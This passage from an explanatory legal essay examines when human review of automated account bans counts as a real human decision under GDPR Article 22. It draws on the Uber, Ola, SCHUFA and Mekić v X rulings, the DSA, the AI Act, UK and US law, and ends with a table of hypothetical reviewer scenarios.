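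Legitimacy concerns whether users have good reason to accept a decision that goes against them. Green cites 2018 work by Binns and colleagues and by Lee reporting that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. This research predates modern chatbots and was not about account bans, so users may feel differently about bans today.

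Many complaints from banned users are about the procedure. Skeadas and colleagues write that a ban feels arbitrary when users don't know the reason for it or see others break the same rules without penalty. They cite work at Yale suggesting that fairer procedures have some effect on how users perceive justice and on whether they break the rules again. Software that provided a reason for each ban and applied the rules evenly would address some of these complaints, while a human reviewer who gave no reasons would not.

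Users often can't tell whether a person or a machine decided. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one banned user writes that the appeal felt like "a second automated step". A person may have read the appeal, but quickly and without replying to anything the user said. Conversely, a platform could make users feel heard by giving a chatbot a human name. Users might then rate the process as fairer because they had been deceived. Surveys of perceived fairness are therefore useful evidence about legitimacy, but they can't establish it.

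Griffin and Stallman doubt that a quick look by a badly paid worker serves anyone's dignity, and the same doubt applies to all of these aims. A moderator with seconds per case can't read the account's history or consider an apology, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a system they didn't design. To the user, the review feels like another automated rejection, but the platform can say that a person confirmed the ban. This may be worse for users than openly automated enforcement, because the human confirmation makes a wrongful ban look more credible to employers, journalists and courts.

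The objection is convincing against that kind of review, but it doesn't show that good review is impossible. As in the earlier argument for appeals, the same staff could spend much longer on each case if they handled far fewer. Users whose cases they no longer reviewed would then depend on the software and the people who supervise it.

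## When the law counts a decision as a human one

Having a moderator approve each ban in a few seconds may not satisfy the law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. European courts and regulators examine what the person did, and what the platform can prove about it, before accepting that a person made the decision.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a platform can violate it even if the user never objects.

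Closing an account meets the condition about effects more readily than removing a post, though both are decisions. Closing an account ends the user's contract with the platform, and in guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection regulators give cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. Under the guidelines, other effects must be important enough to deserve attention. Losing an account that provides an income would meet that test, but losing one holiday photo probably would not.

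Vargas Penagos argues for a lower threshold. He says moderation decisions generally have legal effects, because a platform that enforces its terms is applying a contract. On this view, a platform would need an exception to Article 22 even to let software remove a duplicate comment. But the article's phrase "similarly significantly" suggests that lawmakers had fairly serious legal effects in mind.

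Article 22 protects only individuals, so the No Kings Coalition could not have relied on it for its own account, even in the EU. An organiser who lost a personal account in the same ban might have had a claim.

Software may still make such a decision alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
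- The person has explicitly consented.

A platform that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the user obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This means software can close the account and a person can step in later. If no exception applies, a person has to play a meaningful part before the ban takes effect.

The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. Facebook can plausibly argue that it could not run its service if people had to decide on every fake account. A delivery company that deactivates six couriers a day would find that much harder to argue. Consent is an even weaker basis, because accepting a long list of terms is hardly explicit consent to automated bans, and someone who needs the account for work can't freely refuse.

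The rules are stricter if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as a person's religion, political opinions or sexuality. The platform then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could matter for bans over extremism or hate speech, because posts on those subjects often reveal the author's politics or religion.

### What a reviewer has to do

The remaining condition is that software alone made the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola cases, explains that under the 2018 guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human role is only symbolic, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, quotes another passage from the guidelines, which says that a decision is no longer solely automated if a person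 reviews it and takes other factors into account. A moderator who sees only the software's score cannot do this.

The Dutch data protection authority proposed in March 2025 that reviewers must also use their authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. This is harder to check, because a reviewer who has upheld 500 bans in a row may be careless, or the software may have been right every time. Adding known mistakes to the reviewer's queue, as suggested earlier for measuring automation bias, would help show which is true.

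In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have had no effective protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

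By the same reasoning, a classifier's score could count as the decision if moderators nearly always follow it. The comparison is closest when a platform sends scores to an outside moderation company. The ruling's reach is less clear when one company both scores and closes the account, since the user then knows whom to hold responsible. A high rate of agreement would not by itself show that the score determined the outcome, because careful reviewers would often agree with accurate software.

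### The Uber and Ola drivers

The most detailed European rulings on what counts as a human decision about an account concern four Uber drivers whom the company accused of fraud. Uber closed their accounts and told them the decision was final. It gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud.

Uber said people had made the decisions. The law firm BDK Advokati's summary, *Uber judgment*, describes the process. Software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then examined the case, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Both had to agree before Uber closed the account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found the human involvement meaningful.

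On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber failed to show that the team's part was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with the driver after a temporary block.

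The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. The driver did not dispute this, and the court considered it plausible enough that a person had really been involved.

Both courts heard much the same description of Uber's process, but the appeal court wanted proof that Uber had followed it in these drivers' cases. BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before a company decides. That may go too far, because under the regulators' guidelines a review without an interview might be enough if the reviewer considered other evidence and could change the result, and the platform kept a record. An interview is good evidence that a person took part, but it doesn't prove that they considered what they were told.

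The drivers also wanted to know how the software had reached its conclusions. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Uber replied that disclosing this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court held that Uber could not withhold everything. According to Metikoš, the appeal rulings require companies to disclose the factors they considered and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons.

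The court limited this duty to decisions that software makes alone, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed lost that claim too. Involving a person can therefore weaken a user's right to an explanation under the GDPR. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. He notes that Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. The DSA now gives users of online platforms some protection, because it requires reasons for a ban whether or not a person was involved.

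The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, concerned penalties and scores more than closed accounts. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision that reduced drivers' earnings. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognized a right to such an explanation. On appeal the drivers also sought information about a "fraud probability score" that Ola assigned them. The SCHUFA ruling matters for work platforms because a score like this can affect what a driver earns long before anyone considers closing the account.

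Another group of drivers had won a case against Uber in early 2021. The court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But the court ruled by default because Uber had not defended itself, so the judgment gives little guidance on what a reviewer must do.

#### What followed

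The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning in 2023. In October of that year, the district court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered the company to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

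In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French regulator, states that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in any of these decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said they "should have been looked at first by a human being".

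Uber is appealing the fine. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many drivers the system affected.

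The authority treated even temporary blocks as significant because drivers could not earn money while blocked. A platform that automatically freezes a driver's account until a person can review it therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, even in countries that have not yet implemented the Platform Work Directive's stricter rule. A freeze of a few hours on an ordinary social media account is less likely to count as significant.

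Drivers are also starting to use Article 22 to challenge decisions that don't suspend or terminate their accounts. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a Dutch class action, argues that Uber violates the article when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human involvement.

### A milder measure on X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, posted on X about the privacy implications of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse. X's automated systems linked the post to child sexual exploitation and made his account harder to find, a restriction often called a shadowban. He could still use most of the service. Three months later, X told him which post had led to the restriction and said it had lifted the restriction after a review.

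Mekić brought two cases, which the Amsterdam District Court decided on consecutive days in July 2024. In the data protection case, the court treated the shadowban as an automated decision under Article 22 that significantly affected Mekić, who used the account professionally, so X had to explain it. A measure milder than a ban can therefore have a significant enough effect to fall under Article 22 if the user depends on the account. The same restriction might not count for someone who mainly shares jokes with friends.

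He lost part of that case. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta (2024) report in *Shadowbanned on X* that he also asked to see any "blacklists" that included him, which X denied having. The court thought it reasonable to assume that they existed but found that he had not provided enough evidence.

The other case, about the DSA and Mekić's contract with X, did not depend on whether a person had made the decision. Mekić paid for a premium account, and the court held that X had broken the contract by restricting it. X relied on a term that let it limit paid services without notice or explanation, but the court found the term unfair. The aim of stopping child abuse material did not justify the restriction either, because the post contained none. The court awarded damages of $1.87 and ordered X to give Mekić a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 a day if it did not.

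X also argued that it handles too many posts to give everyone the reasons the DSA requires. The court rejected this because the DSA places its heaviest duties on the largest platforms. But it did not formally declare that X had violated the duty to give reasons, because Mekić had learned the reasons during the proceedings. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta add that X describes its moderation as always including a person, although in court it blamed automated systems for the mistake.

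### Whether the DSA authorises automated bans

Article 22 permits automated decisions if EU law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Vargas Penagos argues that the DSA does both for content moderation, and that its safeguards include disclosure duties and a supervised complaint system. He thinks a right to human review of every moderation decision would defeat much of the purpose of automating them.

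The DSA never expressly permits platforms to close accounts by software alone. It regulates automated moderation that platforms already use, and it applies without prejudice to the GDPR. A court could reasonably conclude that a duty to disclose an automated decision does not authorise the platform to make one. Vargas Penagos has a stronger case for suspensions under Article 23, because the DSA itself requires platforms to impose them. But Article 23 also requires an individual assessment, which the software would have to be capable of making.

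The dispute matters most for appeals. If the DSA authorises automated bans, users have the DSA's safeguards, but scholars disagree about whether these include a person who reads each complaint. If the DSA does not authorise them, a platform will usually have to rely on the contract exception, which lets users demand human intervention in their own case.

The DSA may not be enough for users of small companies, because most of these companies are exempt from its complaint rules. They might never reach a person, and it is hard to see how that would satisfy the requirement for suitable safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR. Reading the two laws together would avoid this problem by letting software close accounts where the DSA's safeguards apply in full and requiring platforms to give a person the final say whenever a user contests a ban.

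### Changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may use automated decisions. PPC Land reports that under this text, a company could let software decide alone even if a person could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception much easier to use. The delivery company with six deactivations a day could no longer lose merely because it had enough staff to make those decisions, although the Platform Work Directive would still require a human decision.

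Member state governments seem unwilling to go that far. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main amendments to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22.

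Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides agree on a new law, the current Article 22 applies. The package would also repeal parts of the 2019 regulation on business users, so sellers who rely on its 30 days' notice have reason to follow the talks.

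The UK relaxed its version in February 2026, when rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition. Companies may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. Under British law, most bans therefore no longer need human review until the user appeals.

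The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". To assess this, a company must consider how far it relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Whether humans were meaningfully involved, the question that decided the Uber case, therefore still matters in Britain, but it now determines whether the user gets these safeguards, not usually whether the ban is lawful.

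### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including those that employers use to allocate tasks, monitor performance or decide whether to end a working relationship. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

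The Act does not require a person to decide each case, so it adds less for platform workers than the Platform Work Directive does. It mainly makes companies design software that people can oversee. Workers will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person took the final decision. This fills part of the gap that Metikoš criticised.

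Ordinary content moderation is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Parliament wanted to include the systems that recommend posts on social media, but the final text left them out. The Commission can add new uses to the list if they pose a comparable risk. For now, someone who loses an Instagram account must rely on the GDPR and the DSA, while a courier will also benefit from the Act.

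### How US law differs

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over removed posts and closed accounts, and platforms can also argue that the First Amendment protects their choices about what to publish. As a result, a banned user usually can't win a case just because no person reviewed the ban.

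State and local rules offer some protection, mainly to workers. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations impose new duties on companies that use automated technology for significant decisions, including suspending or terminating employees and contractors. These duties do not apply if a person is sufficiently involved, which means that the person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test closely resembles the one in the European guidelines, but the California rules mostly give people notice, information and a qualified right to opt out.

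### Would this reviewer's part count?

A ban probably falls outside Article 22 if a person could have kept the account open, considered more than the software's result, and did so before the ban took effect. The platform also needs evidence that these conditions were met in the particular case. The table applies this test to hypothetical reviewers.

| What the reviewer did | Would it count? | Why |
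|---|---|---|
| Saw the software's score and clicked "approve" | No | The reviewer considered nothing else |
| Signed off with a colleague, but left no record of what they examined | Probably not | Uber lost on similar facts |
| Read the whole file, but had no power to reject the ban | No | The reviewer could not change the result |
| Checked the posts and login history, recorded reasons and agreed with the software | Probably yes | Agreeing with the software does not make the decision automated |
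| Interviewed the user and was free to keep the account open | Yes | The interview is strong evidence of a real human part |
| Audited a sample of other bans that month | No | Nobody examined this user's case |
| Heard an appeal after software had closed the account | Not for the original ban | The appeal can still provide the safeguard that an exception requires |
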